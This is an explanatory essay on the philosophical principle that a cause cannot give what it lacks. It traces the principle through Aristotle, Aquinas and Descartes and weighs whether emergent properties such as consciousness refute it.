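# The principle that a cause cannot give what it lacks, and whether emergent properties refute it

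## What the principle says and why emergence is a problem for it

The containment principle is the claim that whatever a cause gives to its effect must already be in the cause in some way. Philosophers from the Middle Ages to the present have used it in arguments about God, the soul, the origin of life and the place of mind in nature. Simple cases fit it well. When a hot iron warms cold water, the water gains heat that the iron had, and an iron as cold as the water could not warm it.

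Other cases seem to break the principle. Someone strikes a match and drops it, and a forest burns. The fire is far larger than the match's flame, and before the match was struck there was no flame at all. Yet Linford (2025), in *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere*, lists the match and the forest fire among the standard examples of cause and effect.

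A defender of the principle can reply by enlarging the cause. Dry wood and air contributed more to the forest fire than the match did, and the principle concerns everything that contributed. *ID theory, Aquinas, and the origin of life* (Feser, 2010) gives a more everyday example. A leaky tap and a fizzy tablet on the floor together make a sticky red puddle, although the water is not red and the tablet is not liquid. Enlarging the cause helps, but not enough, because the wood, air and match together still contained no fire before the match was struck. So the defender must also read the words "in some way" loosely. A torch that lights another torch has fire just as its effect does, but on Feser's account the struck match had fire only in the sense that it had a power to make fire which other things lack.

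The versions of the principle differ in how far they relax those words. A property here is any feature of a thing, such as an apple's redness or its weight. The scholastics (the philosophers of the medieval universities and their successors) used "perfection" to mean a positive quality that makes a thing more complete, such as life or knowledge.

- The strict version: the cause must have the very property it gives, as a hot thing heats.
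- The graded version: the cause must have that property or a greater perfection, so an effect never ranks above its cause.
- The broad version: the cause must have the property itself, a greater perfection, or merely the power to produce it.

The scholastics distinguished having a property formally (the property itself), eminently (something greater that covers it) and virtually (the power to produce it). The struck match refutes the strict version of the principle. It does little against the graded version, which cannot be tested without a ranking of things, and it is not obvious that a fire ranks above a forest. No case could refute the broad version, since whatever starts a fire had the power to start one. Pruss (2025), in *A Thomistic argument for the Principle of Proportional Causality*, credits a student, Colin Causey, with the point that adding mere power to the list makes the principle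 trivial. Carl (2020), in *Thomas Aquinas on the Proportionate Causes of Living Species*, similarly concludes that the principle, read this way, requires only that a cause be able to cause what it causes.

Followers of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, now usually call the principle proportionate causality. Scholars of Descartes, who required at least as much reality in the cause as in the effect, call it causal adequacy or containment. It also has a Latin tag, *nemo dat quod non habet*, "no one gives what he does not have". The reference entry *Principle of Proportionate Causality* treats the tag as an informal expression of the rule that no effect can be greater than its efficient cause or causes. Aquinas preferred other wordings, for instance that an effect cannot exceed its cause or be more powerful than it. As Carl points out, "nothing gives what it does not have" appears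 in Aquinas's works only in objections, the opposing arguments that Aquinas sets out in order to answer them. Another drawback of the tag is that it suggests a transfer, as when one person hands another a coin. Hot iron does lose the heat that water gains from it, but a torch that lights another keeps burning as before.

### Two claims that sound the same

Arguments for the containment principle often rely on two related claims. The first is that everything that begins to exist has a cause. The encyclopedia entry *Causality, Principle of* lists "Whatever comes to be has a cause" among its usual wordings. Linford takes the claim to be one of metaphysical or physical necessity, because logical necessity would be too strong (denying the claim seems to involve no contradiction) and a regularity that merely happened to hold would be too weak. On any of these readings, the claim requires a cause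 but doesn't specify what the cause must be like. The second claim is that nothing comes from nothing. It requires that something exist beforehand, but it doesn't specify what that thing must be like either.

These two claims also differ from each other, as Aristotle's distinction between efficient and material causes helps show. An efficient cause brings a thing or a change about, while a material cause is the stuff that makes the thing up. When an earthquake raises a wave, the earthquake is the efficient cause and the water is the material cause. A wave that rose from still water with no push would have come from something, the water, but would have had no efficient cause. Conversely, *Causation Ex Nihilo* (2023) asks whether a fact could be caused without anything causing it. The chapter adapts the picture of a machine that takes in facts and puts out the facts they cause. The machine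 never puts out an uncaused fact, but it puts out a "zero-caused" fact without any input. Whether zero-causation is possible is an open question, but the idea is different from that of having no cause.

The two neighbouring claims can both be true while the containment principle is false. In an imagined world, there is a law that a feeling occurs wherever unfeeling matter falls into a certain arrangement. Each feeling has a cause, which is the matter's falling into that arrangement, and each comes from something, which is the matter. Yet beforehand the matter had neither feeling nor anything greater than feeling. Such a world may be impossible, but showing that would take a further argument, because both neighbouring claims are true in it.

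Descartes thought the further argument was short, since anything in the effect that was not already in the cause would have come from nothing. The present-day philosopher Bruentrup makes the same move in *Emergent Panpsychism*. He starts from the maxim that nothing can emerge out of nothing and restates it "more precisely" as the claim that nothing can give what it does not possess. But this changes the claim rather than making it more precise. "From nothing" can mean that no thing existed beforehand, or that this feature did not exist beforehand, and common sense firmly supports the maxim only in the first sense. When a river rounds a jagged stone, neither the water nor the stone was round beforehand, yet nobody concludes that the roundness came from nothing. A defender may answer that roundness is only matter rearranged and that feeling is something more. That may well be right, but it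 is a separate claim about feeling that is not part of the maxim.

The Roman poet Lucretius, one of the most famous defenders of "nothing from nothing," denied containment outright, which also shows that a person can hold the first claim without the second. In *De Rerum Natura* (William Ellery Leonard's translation of 1916), he sets down as nature's first law that "Nothing from nothing ever yet was born." He argues from the order in nature. If things needed no fixed seeds, men might rise out of the sea and birds burst from the sky, and trees would not keep to their own fruits. Linford finds a close relative of this argument in Thomas Hobbes, Jonathan Edwards and Arthur Prior, who used it to argue that whatever begins has a cause. Otherwise, they held, nothing would explain why things of any kind do not spring up at any time and in any place. Linford doubts that causes are the only possible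 source of such order. Even if the argument succeeds, it does not support containment, because a world in which feeling always arises from one arrangement of unfeeling matter, and never from any other, would still be orderly.

In the second book of the same poem, Lucretius argues that feeling creatures come from elements that feel nothing. Some of his evidence is bad, since worms do not arise from wet dung, but some is better, such as the chick that comes from an egg. In his best-known argument, he mocks the idea that a creature that feels must have elements that feel. By the same reasoning, a man who laughs would need elements that laugh, and a philosopher would need elements that philosophise and ask what their own elements were, and so on for ever. He concludes that feeling, like laughter, can arise from elements that lack it. This is a strong argument against the strict version of the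 principle. It is weaker against anyone who asks only for some faint experience in the elements and accepts that laughter comes from the way they combine. It does not count against the graded version if something greater than feeling was also at work.

### Emergence

What Lucretius describes is now called emergence. An emergent property of a whole depends on the parts, but none of the parts has it. This sense of the word comes from the nineteenth-century writer G. H. Lewes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, he used it for effects that can't be calculated by adding up their causes, unlike the weight of a heap, which is the sum of the weights of its parts. *The Material Mind* treats absence from the parts as the traditional condition on emergence and warns that it is hard to say what "new" means without counting every property of every whole as emergent.

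Emergence can be weak or strong, and the difference matters for the principle. In weak emergence, the new property follows from the parts, their arrangement and the laws that govern them. A traffic jam is an example. No single car is a jam, and a jam can move backwards along a road while every car in it moves forwards. But someone who knew where each car was and how each driver behaved could work out that the jam would form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead defines weak emergence by unpredictability or surprise. That definition makes weak emergence depend on what observers know, but a jam is a property of the whole even if it surprises nobody.

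In strong emergence, a whole has a power that does not follow from its parts, their arrangement and their laws. No example is undisputed, but the usual candidate is conscious experience. The pain of a toothache would be an everyday example if it affects what the sufferer does and could not be deduced even from complete knowledge of nerve cells. C. D. Broad, the Cambridge philosopher whose 1925 book gave the idea its classic form, imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knew the whole structure of the physical world and could do any calculation. Broad held that even the archangel could not have predicted what it is like to see blue. On this view, a basic law with no further explanation links the experience to the matter.

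A traffic jam is only cars in a certain arrangement, so it is not clear that the cars have given anything they lacked. A strongly emergent experience would conflict directly with the principle, because it would be a real addition to the world and its causes would have contained neither it nor anything from which it follows.

### Four claims that cannot all be true

Few people find the principle compelling when it is applied to matches, but many do when it is applied to minds. Pruss illustrates the contrast with two lists. The first has cases in which the principle looks plainly false, such as two parents who are bad at mathematics having a child who is a genius at it, or monkeys at typewriters happening to produce a beautiful poem. The second has cases in which even doubters sense a puzzle, such as how the conscious could come from the non-conscious, or how things that represent could come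 from stuff that represents nothing. Pruss first suggests that the effects on the first list differ from their causes in degree and those on the second differ in kind, but then concedes that this distinction is not sharp enough, since dogs came from wolves and are a different kind of animal.

For mind, the puzzle takes the form of four claims, each of which has something to be said for it:

1. Whatever a cause gives to its effect must already be in the cause in some way.
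2. The first matter had no mind.
3. Minds exist, and they began.
4. Matter of that kind was their whole cause.

The third and fourth claims together imply that mindless matter gave rise to mind. The first claim then implies that mind was already in that matter in some way, which the second claim denies. The billions of years in between make no difference, because if no cause ever passes on more than it has, the last effect in a long chain of causes can't have anything that was missing at the start.

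Whether the four claims contradict each other depends on what "in some way" means. On the strict version of the principle, they contradict each other as they stand. On the graded version, the second claim must also say that the first matter had nothing greater than mind, which few would dispute of a cloud of hydrogen. On the broad version, all four claims can be true together, because matter might have had no mind and still have had the power to produce one. They would conflict only if the second claim denied matter even that power, and it would then contradict the third and fourth claims without the principle. Anyone who uses the principle to show that mind cannot have come from matter therefore needs the strict version or the graded one.

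One of four responses to this problem is to reject the principle, as strong emergentists do. Broad did so, in effect, by treating the laws that tie experience to matter as brute facts. The philosopher Samuel Alexander wrote in 1920 that people should accept the emergence of new qualities with "natural piety". This response leaves a law unexplained exactly where an explanation would be most welcome. Lucretius also rejects the principle, but tries to leave less unexplained by attributing the whole difference between a log and an animal to the size, shape, motion and arrangement of their particles.

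Panpsychists keep the principle and deny the second claim. They hold that the basic constituents of matter have some form of experience, and Bruentrup finds the emergence of minds from a world without even the faintest experience unintelligible. *Panpsychism, Emergentism and the Metaphysics of Causation* (2016) argues that the dispute between these first two camps is fundamentally about causation, because panpsychism needs a strong account of it, emergentism entails a weak one, and no one can hold both. If so, examples drawn from minds alone will not persuade either camp to adopt the other's view.

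Reductionists deny the third claim in the sense that the puzzle needs. They agree that there are people who think and feel, and that once there were none, but they deny that a mind is anything "over and above" organised matter. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Emergence in Mind* uses that phrase to distinguish what is emergent from what is not. If a mind is related to nerve cells as a traffic jam is to cars, then matter produced a new arrangement but nothing else that it would have needed to possess already. Pruss, who has sympathy for the principle, thinks everyone can agree that this is the most plausible way to resist it. Reductionists still have to show how the reduction works, which is harder for a toothache than for a traffic jam.

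Theists and dualists deny the fourth claim and add a further cause. Dualists hold that mind is a different kind of thing from matter, so matter cannot be its whole source. For theists, the further cause is God, who lacks nothing that creatures have. Feser sets out an argument of this type for life: living things differ in kind from non-living things, and a cause cannot give what it does not have, so non-living things cannot produce living ones by themselves. He reports that Aquinas's followers disagree about what follows. Some infer a special act of creation, while others hold that certain lifeless processes always had the power to produce life, within a natural order that God sustains.

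## Having a property formally, eminently or virtually: the scholastic principle

The idea behind the containment principle is older than the scholastics. Aristotle argues in the *Metaphysics* that actuality comes before potentiality. A grain of corn is potentially a plant, and the plant it grows into is actually one. Aristotle distinguishes three senses in which the actual comes first. One is definition, since nobody can explain what "able to build" means without mentioning building. Another is substance, which Aquinas's commentary on the passage interprets as perfection. A man is prior to a boy in this sense, although the boy exists earlier, because the man has the complete form that the boy is growing towards.

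Priority in time is more complicated. Each grain exists before the plant that grows from it, so within the life of one plant potentiality comes first. But the grain came from an earlier plant. Aristotle concludes that only something actual can make the potential actual, "man from man, musician by musician," and that whatever comes to be owes its existence to something of the same species. For living things this amounts to the strict version of the principle. It is easy to satisfy in Aristotle's world, which had no beginning, because every horse has parents. Learning is a harder case. People learn the harp by playing it, so beginners seem to do what they cannot yet do. Aristotle answers that a learner must already have some part of the skill, because whatever is changing has already changed in part.

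A worse difficulty was that Aristotle, as Carl points out, also believed that flies come from rotting flesh and oysters from slimy mud, without a parent fly or oyster. Aquinas accepted both the rule and this belief, so he had to find something else to fill the parents' role.

Besides the rule that an effect cannot exceed its cause, Aquinas often uses a related saying, that nothing acts beyond its species. Carl finds that the tag "nothing gives what it does not have" appears in Aquinas only in objections. Aquinas therefore never states it in those words as his own view, which is a good reason not to rest an interpretation on it. He may still have accepted it, because he often grants an objector's principle and denies only that it applies to the case. The modern name, proportionate causality, has only slightly more basis in Aquinas. Carl notes that when Aquinas writes of a proportion between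 causes and effects, he usually means something else, for instance that universal effects need universal causes and particular effects need particular ones.

### Three ways of having a property

Aquinas gives one of the clearest statements of the principle in an article of the *Summa theologiae*, Aquinas's best-known work, *Whether the perfections of all things are in God*. Any perfection in an effect must also be in its efficient cause, either in the same form or "in a more eminent degree". Carl reports that recent interpreters, Feser among them, work with three options instead of two:

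- Formally: the fire that heats a pan is itself hot.
- Eminently: on the scholastic view, God makes bodies without being a body, because God has in a higher way whatever is good in bodies.
- Virtually: an animal's semen feels nothing, but Aquinas held that it has the power to produce the offspring's "sensitive soul", the source of life and feeling in an animal.

"Virtually" does not mean "almost" here. It comes from *virtus*, a Latin word for power.

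Aquinas uses "virtually" rather differently in the article on God's perfections. He says there that every effect exists beforehand virtually in its efficient cause, and he contrasts this with the way it exists beforehand in its matter. A statue exists in a block of marble only in the sense that someone could carve it, which is an imperfect way to exist. An effect that exists virtually in its efficient cause exists "not in a more imperfect, but in a more perfect way". Virtual possession in this article is therefore much the same as eminent possession, rather than a third and weaker option. Yet semen surely does not have a soul in a more perfect way than the animal does. Aquinas applies the same word to causes that are superior to their effects and to things that merely pass a power on, and much of the later trouble with the principle comes from confusing the two.

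### Causes that do not resemble their effects

Aquinas calls a cause univocal when it has the same form as its effect, as when a horse begets a horse. An equivocal cause has a different form from its effect. The usual example is the sun, which brings plants to life in spring without being a plant. Decaen (2015) explains in *An Inductive Study of the Notion of Equivocal Causality in St. Thomas* that the terms come from the theory of names. A word applies univocally to two things when it has the same definition for both, as "animal" does for a man and an ox, and equivocally when the definitions differ. Two things may share an equivocal word by accident, as with the bat that flies and the bat that hits a ball, or for a reason, as when people call both an animal and the weather healthy. Equivocal causes are like the second case. If the name of the effect applies to the cause at all, it applies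 in a stretched but intelligible sense.

Aquinas also used the sun as an example of something that gives heat without being hot in the ordinary sense. In the old astronomy, heavenly bodies never decay, and heating is one of the changes by which things decay, so heavenly bodies could not have ordinary heat. Since the sun warms the earth, Aquinas reasoned that something in it must do what heat does in a fire. In fact the sun is extremely hot, which makes it a univocal cause of heat by Aquinas's own definitions. The example works only for the sun's other effects, such as the growth of plants.

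Decaen finds two descriptions of equivocal causes in Aquinas. In the *Summa contra gentiles*, an earlier work, Aquinas writes that such a cause has the form of its effect in a *different* way. In the *Summa theologiae*, and in most other places, he writes that the cause has it in a *higher* way. Decaen considers the first description broader and more rudimentary, and the second narrower and more proper. Almost any cause has its effect in a "different" way if the power to produce the effect counts as having it, but only a superior cause can have it in a higher way. The first description therefore leads to the broad version of the principle and the second to the graded version.

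In some of Decaen's examples, the cause clearly ranks above its effect, as an animal ranks above the hair it grows. A book is a harder case. It can make its reader wise, and Decaen allows that one might call the book itself wise in an extended sense, but it does not rank above its reader. The natural reply is that the wisdom came from the author and the book only carried it.

In a treatise on angels that Carl quotes, Aquinas argues that a parent horse can cause the nature of a horse in its foal, but not that nature as such. A cause of the nature as such would have to cause it in everything that has it, including the parent horse, which would then have to cause itself. Since that is impossible, Aquinas infers that something above all horses causes the species as a whole. The Platonists had proposed a form of horse that exists apart from matter, but Aquinas follows Aristotle and says the cause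 is a heavenly body.

Aquinas liked to repeat an Aristotelian remark that makes this point, "man and the sun generate man". In *Of The Production Of Man From Man As To The Soul*, he gives it a physical mechanism in which semen contains heat from the heavenly bodies, and the power of the parent's soul works together with theirs. Carl concludes that no animal has its nature in such a way that it could give that nature to another unaided. So in Aquinas, a parent generating offspring is the most obvious illustration of "no one gives what he does not have", but having the nature is not enough to pass it on.

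The argument for a universal cause is not very strong. It assumes that a nature needs its own cause, in addition to the causes of each thing that has it. Anyone who thinks that the causes of individual horses together explain why there are horses won't accept this assumption.

### Tools

An axe can make a couch without being anything like one. Aquinas explains this in *Whether the sacraments are the cause of grace* by distinguishing a principal cause, which acts by its own form, from an instrumental cause, which acts only because a principal cause moves it. The couch resembles the craft in the mind of the craftsman, who is the principal cause, rather than the axe, which is his instrument.

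On this account, an axe has two actions. It cuts because it is sharp, and it makes a couch only because a craftsman is using it. It contributes to the couch by cutting wood, and contributing through its own action in this way distinguishes an instrument from a mere token. Aquinas contrasts the axe with a leaden coin that a man hands over to receive a hundred pounds by the king's command. The coin does nothing to produce the money, so it is a sign and not a cause.

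The principle does not apply to instruments. In *Whether the attaining of glory is an effect of this sacrament*, an objector argues that the Eucharist cannot bring anyone to heavenly glory, because a lesser thing does not bring about a greater one and nothing acts outside its species. Aquinas replies that the sacrament acts as an instrument, and that an instrument can produce a greater effect. Carl cites an earlier text with the same qualification, that a thing cannot act beyond its species by its own power but can by the power of whatever is using it, as a saw does when it gives wood the form of a bench.

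The principle therefore applies only to principal causes. The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez later drew on the same link in *Metaphysical Disputations*, where he asks whether a quality such as heat can be the principal cause of another quality or is only a tool of the thing that has it. One reason to think it can be a principal cause is that the effect is no more perfect than the quality that produced it.

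The exemption is plainly right for saws, since we can see the carpenter using them. But it also lets a defender of the principle answer any counterexample. Whenever something lower seems to produce something higher, the defender can call it an instrument and infer a higher cause that is using it. That inference may be correct, but it assumes the principle, so the inferred cause cannot count as evidence for the principle.

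### Rotting meat and the mule

Aquinas had to explain a case of this kind because, like nearly everyone before the seventeenth century, he believed that small animals arise from decaying matter without parents. That is false (maggots hatch from flies' eggs), but his explanation shows what he thought the principle would allow.

As Carl reconstructs it, the process begins when ordinary heat acts on matter that happens to be in a suitable state. The heat in a rotting carcass has no tendency towards one animal rather than another, so the maggot is an accident relative to the heat, but not relative to the heavenly bodies, which work to bring out every form that matter can take. Aquinas compares this to someone who rubs a patient without intending to heal, after which the patient recovers. The recovery is accidental relative to the person rubbing, but the nature that regulates the body was already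 working towards health.

Aquinas still has to explain how a lifeless star can produce a living animal. He takes up the problem in *De potentia*, in a series of objections that Carl follows closely. One objector applies the graded version of the principle to the origin of life, citing Augustine's teaching that any living substance outranks any non-living one. The objector concludes that a heavenly body, which is not alive, cannot produce a soul that is a source of life. Aquinas replies that the heavenly body acts in the power of the living substance that moves it, whether that is an angel or God. He adds that, according to the philosophers, the heavenly bodies are themselves alive.

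The objector then argues that whatever a thing receives, it receives in its own manner, so a lifeless body could take in a living mover's power only in a lifeless form. Aquinas answers that the power is in the heavenly body as the craftsman's art is in the tool, as an "intention", something like a direction on its way to the work, and not as a complete form. On this account, a maggot needs the decaying flesh, the heat, the heavenly body and a living being that moves the heavenly body, and only the living being satisfies the graded version of the principle.

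Carl doubts that the living mover does as much as this suggests, and compares the mover to a baker. The baker intends to make bread, but the oven's fire turns the dough into bread, and the fire does not get that power from anything in the baker's mind. If falling stones happened to grind some wheat, light rain wetted the flour and a brushfire heated the dough, the result would be bread made without a baker. Carl argues that if the heavens could somehow turn without a mover, they would likewise still produce living things from rotting matter. If this reading is correct, Aquinas's account technically satisfies the graded version, but the natural power to produce life belongs to something that is not alive.

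A defender can reply that a brushfire might make bread once by luck, whereas carcasses were believed to breed maggots every summer, and that regular results need a cause that aims at them. That may be so, but this argument about regularity and purpose gives no reason to think that the cause must contain what it gives.

Aquinas thought that rotting matter could produce plants and simple animals, but that "perfect" animals, those with many different organs, needed parents of their own species. He reported that Avicenna, a Persian philosopher of the early eleventh century, believed even human beings could arise without parents under the right conditions.

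Carl's main result is that Aquinas's answer to Avicenna rests on the complexity of the effect, not on the principle that an effect cannot exceed its cause. Aquinas already allowed the sun's heat to produce animals that move and sense, so the rank of the effect could not be the obstacle. But diffuse heat cannot shape elaborate organs, whereas semen, in Aristotle's biology, heats matter in a structured way. Aquinas's argument relies on a general rule that a remote cause needs more intermediaries to produce a stronger effect. For example, a furnace can warm something across the room, but to set it alight someone has to carry the flame over with a candle. Carl concludes that if some other physical agent could do the shaping, Aquinas would have no metaphysical objection to a horse that arose by chance. Aquinas's followers still dispute whether this leaves room for evolution.

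In *The Seventh Day*, the part of the *Summa* on the end of the creation story, an objector argues that God cannot have finished creating on the seventh day, because new species still appear. Aquinas answers that nothing made since then has been totally new. Some things already existed in their matter, as the first woman did in Adam's rib, and others existed in their causes as well. If rotting matter yields a new species, that species already existed in powers that the stars and the elements received at the beginning. Mules also existed beforehand in their causes, since they come from a donkey and a horse.

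Carl cites a passage in *De potentia* where Aquinas treats the mule as a species of its own, between the horse and the donkey. Aquinas does not avoid the difficulty by calling the mule a defective horse, with its sterility as proof that it is not a species. Aristotle did not accept the argument from sterility either. He considered the idea that mules are sterile because their parents differ in species, but dismissed it as "too general and empty" because the other hybrids he knew of were fertile. He attributed the mule's sterility instead to the low fertility of horses and donkeys.

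The mule is a clear counterexample to the strict version, because neither of its parents is a mule, but it is less clear whether it counts against the graded version. Decaen suggests that the parent horse has in a more perfect way the nature that the mule has deficiently. But a species in its own right is not just a deficient horse, and if the mule stands between its parents, it presumably ranks above one of them. Perhaps the two parents together contain everything in the mule. Aquinas does not say so in *The Seventh Day*. He requires only that nature already contain active powers able to produce the new species, which is the broad version. He requires no more there for animals that come from rotting matter, although his answer in *De potentia* adds a living mover. Both versions therefore have some basis in Aquinas.

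### The triviality problem

The objection that Pruss credits to Colin Causey applies to the broad version. It needs only a few steps:

1. To have a property virtually is to have the power to produce it.
2. Whatever produces a property had the power to produce it.
3. So whatever produces a property had it virtually.
4. The broad version requires a cause to have what it produces formally, eminently or virtually, and by step 3 every cause meets the last of these conditions.
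5. So the broad version amounts to the claim that whatever causes a property can cause that property.

The first step is a definition, and nobody would deny the second. Since the argument uses no facts about fires, animals or minds, its conclusion would hold even if stones could produce thinking beings. Formal and eminent possession no longer make any difference, because a hot thing that heats another also has the power to heat it.

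Carl reaches the same result and remarks that the principle "doesn't tell us very much on its own". When theologians apply it to a first cause of everything else, it implies that this cause has every perfection at least virtually. But that means only that the first cause can cause everything else, which was already assumed. As Carl notes, to conclude that this cause is superior to its effects, one must add Aquinas's claim that virtual possession can be a more perfect way of having something.

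Defenders who want to keep "virtually" in the principle must therefore mean more by it than the bare power to produce the effect. Feser, in *Aquinas*, states the principle with all three modes and supports it with the example of a red puddle near a leaky tap. Looking for a further cause besides the water is good reasoning, but it is informative only because we already know what tap water can and cannot do. In the case of matter and mind, what matter can do is in dispute, so the example offers little help.

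The scholastics gave a more ambitious answer with the axiom that an agent acts insofar as it is actual and makes its effect like itself. On this view, every power rests on what the cause already is. Decaen therefore argues that the sun's capacity to heat must contain something of the nature of heat, since otherwise the sun could not heat anything. As it stands, this argument is close to circular, because the only evidence for the likeness is the effect it was meant to explain.

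We can break the circle if we can describe the relevant feature of the cause without mentioning the effect. A chemist can say what is in a match head, and why rubbing it releases heat, without mentioning that matches light fires. The principle would then require every power to rest on other features of its cause. This is a substantive claim, and C. D. Broad, who thought that a basic law simply ties experience to matter, would have denied it. But under this requirement, something lower can still produce something higher, provided that we can find features of the lower thing that explain the effect.

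Eminence could also be measured by the range of things a cause can produce. Aquinas held that a univocal cause shows its whole power in its effect, as a man's power to beget can only beget a human being, while the sun's single power extends beyond any one of the things it helps to produce. So a cause might count as having a property eminently when the property is only one of many things it can bring about. This makes eminence more than the bare power to produce the property, and it doesn't require ranking perfections. The difficulty for the principle's defender is that matter qualifies very easily. Stars, planets and animals all came from clouds of gas, so by this measure such a cloud would have had mind eminently.

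The remaining option is to give up "virtually" and return to the graded version, as Pruss does. That requires a ranking, and Pruss has proposed ordering perfections by whether a person can understand one through another. Aquinas's article on God's perfections has a simpler ranking, in which the more perfect thing has what the less perfect thing has and something more. A living thing is more perfect than one that merely exists, because it both exists and lives, and an intelligent thing exists, lives and also understands.

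This ranking has only a few steps and gives no reason to place a forest fire above a match or a mule above a donkey, so those cases are no longer counterexamples. The graded version then claims only that nothing lifeless produces life and nothing mindless produces a mind, except as the instrument of something higher. Those who believe in emergence deny this. The scholastic distinctions make the claim much clearer, but someone who doubts it will need a separate argument.

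## Descartes: at least as much reality in the cause as in the effect

In 1641 René Descartes set out to rebuild philosophy without relying on the scholastics, but he kept a principle about causes that *Containment, Eminent versus Formal* (Schmaltz, 2016) traces directly to them. Aquinas had applied the principle to fires, horses and stars. Descartes used it to argue from an idea in his own mind to the existence of God.

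In *Meditations on First Philosophy*, Descartes begins by doubting everything he can. By the Third Meditation, he is sure that he exists and thinks, but not yet that bodies exist. He then claims that a "total and efficient cause" must have at least as much reality as its effect. He thinks this is evident by the "natural light", his term for the power of reason to see what nobody can doubt. In support, he asks where an effect could get its reality if not from its cause, and how a cause could give reality it did not have. He infers that nothing can come from nothing, and that what is more perfect cannot come from what is less perfect.

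The second set of objections printed with the book came mainly from the friar Marin Mersenne, who wanted the arguments laid out like geometry. In his reply, Descartes states the principle as the axiom that whatever reality or perfection a thing has "exists formally or eminently in its first and adequate cause". He explains that something has a property eminently when it lacks that property but has others great enough to take its place. He leaves out virtual possession, so his axiom belongs with the graded version of the principle.

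Descartes tells Mersenne's group that the axiom amounts to "nothing comes from nothing". As the river stone example showed, that is true only if a new feature of existing things counts as coming from nothing. He also argues from the fact that nothingness cannot be a cause. The only reason he can see for this is that nothingness would not contain what is in the effect. A simpler reason is that nothingness has no powers. A lump of matter exists and has powers, so comparing it with nothingness doesn't show what it can or can't produce.

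### Degrees of reality

Descartes recognises three degrees of reality, whereas we ordinarily say only that a thing exists or does not. The lowest degree belongs to modes, which are ways that a thing is, such as a stone's shape or a person's thought. Next come finite substances, such as the stone or the person, which he describes as capable of existing by themselves. God, the only infinite substance, has the highest degree. These degrees don't depend on size, so an elephant has no more reality than a mouse.

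In this ranking, things that depend on others for their existence have less reality than the things they depend on. A shape can't exist without something that has that shape, and Descartes believed that a stone or a mind would not last from one moment to the next unless God kept it in being. Thomas Hobbes, who wrote the third set of objections, asked whether reality comes in degrees, so that one thing can be more of a thing than another. Descartes replied that a substance is self-evidently more of a thing than a mode, and an infinite substance more than a finite one.

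Hobbes had a point, because a dance depends on a dancer but exists as fully as the dancer does while it lasts. Even if things can be ranked by dependence, it doesn't follow that no cause can produce something that ranks higher than itself.

Ideas complicate the ranking because they have reality in two ways. An idea's formal reality is the reality it has as an existing thing. Every idea is a mode of some mind, so all ideas have the same low degree of formal reality. An idea's objective reality is the reality it has through what it represents. This sense of "objective" is almost the reverse of today's. The idea of a stone's shape represents a mode, the idea of a stone represents a finite substance, and the idea of God represents an infinite one, so these three ideas have increasing degrees of objective reality.

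### The argument from the idea of God

The argument of the Third Meditation runs roughly as follows:

1. I have an idea of God, an infinite and supremely intelligent and powerful substance that created everything else.
2. Because this idea represents an infinite substance, it has the highest degree of objective reality.
3. The total efficient cause of anything has at least as much reality as its effect.
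4. An idea's representing one thing rather than another is an effect, and needs a cause.
5. So the cause of what an idea represents must have, formally, at least as much reality as the idea has objectively.
6. I am finite, and so is everything else except God.
7. So an infinite substance exists, and it caused my idea.

Step 3 is the principle, and step 5 extends it to what ideas represent. Without step 5, the principle would require very little of an idea's cause, since any mind has enough reality to produce a mode of itself. Descartes allows that one idea can come from another, but holds that the series must end in an original that really has what the ideas only represent.

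The Dutch theologian Caterus, whose comments open *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies* (Jonathan Bennett's version, 2006), rejected step 4. He argued that a thing someone thinks of merely acquires the label "thought of", and that a label needs no cause. Descartes answered with the example of a person who has an idea of a very intricate machine. We can reasonably ask where the intricacy came from, and "from the intellect" is no answer, because it explains why the person has an idea but not why it is an idea of this machine. The person may have seen such a machine, known a great deal of mechanics, or been clever enough to invent it. In each case, Descartes held, the intricacy must exist in the cause, either as such or in a higher form.

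This is a good answer to Caterus, but it helps less with step 5. An inventor who thinks up a new machine does not contain that machine. Its intricacy can be in the inventor only eminently, and it is hard to see what that adds to the power to invent it. If that power is enough, Descartes has to explain why a finite mind could not also invent the idea of God.

Mersenne's group suggested that people could do it by noticing some degree of perfection in themselves, imagining a higher degree, and adding more without end. Descartes replies that such additions never reach a perfection like God's, to which nothing could be added. He also thinks that the idea of the infinite comes first, because people could not recognise that they lack something unless they already had the idea of a more perfect being. This last claim is doubtful, since a child can notice that an older sister is taller without having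 any idea of infinite height.

Hobbes denied that anyone has an idea of God. He compared us to a person born blind, who can feel the warmth of a fire and conclude that something called fire exists without any idea of its shape or colour. In the same way, people reason their way to a first cause and name it God. Descartes answered that Hobbes was restricting the word "idea" to pictures in the imagination, while Descartes used it for whatever the mind directly perceives. That reply is fair, but the blind person's case still raises a problem for Descartes, because a finite mind can put together the description "a being without limits" from "limit" and "without". If understanding such a description is enough for having the idea, the idea doesn't seem to need an infinite cause.

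### Rank and content

Descartes moves between two claims as though they were one. Sepetyi (2021), in *The Problem of Mind-Body Interaction and the Causal Principle*, separates them:

- The ranking claim: the cause has at least as high a degree of reality as the effect.
- The content claim: everything in the effect is also in the cause, formally or eminently.

The content claim and the ranking claim appear within a few lines of each other in the Third Meditation. Descartes first makes the content claim, that a stone can begin to exist only if its cause has, formally or eminently, everything that goes into the stone. He then makes the ranking claim, that heat can come only from something of "at least the same order of perfection as heat".

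The ranking claim does not entail the content claim. A wallet containing fifty pounds is worth as much as a fifty-pound coat, but it doesn't contain a coat. Suppose that the motion of a particle caused a pain. Motion and pain are both modes, so the cause would rank as high as the effect, but the motion would not contain the pain, either as such or in a higher form. The content claim does entail the ranking claim, because a cause that contains everything in its effect, in either of these ways, can't rank below the effect.

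Saying that whatever ranks higher has everything lower eminently might close the gap, but the principle would then give no reason to deny that stones can produce thoughts. Descartes comes close to this view when he considers whether he could be the source of his own ideas of bodies. He reasons that shape and motion are only modes, while he is a substance, so it seems that they could be in him eminently. By the same reasoning, a stone would have every thought eminently, because it is a substance too. Gorham (2002), in *Descartes on the Innateness of All Ideas*, observes that when Descartes discusses eminent possession, he never considers whether material things might have anything eminently.

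Scholars disagree about which claim Descartes held. Sepetyi reports that Daisie Radner, Janet Broughton and Geoffrey Gorham attribute the content claim to him, while Louis Loeb, Mark Bedau and Raffaella De Rosa think he meant only the ranking claim. Sepetyi adds that Descartes's proof of God's existence needs only the ranking claim and that nothing else in his system depends on the content claim.

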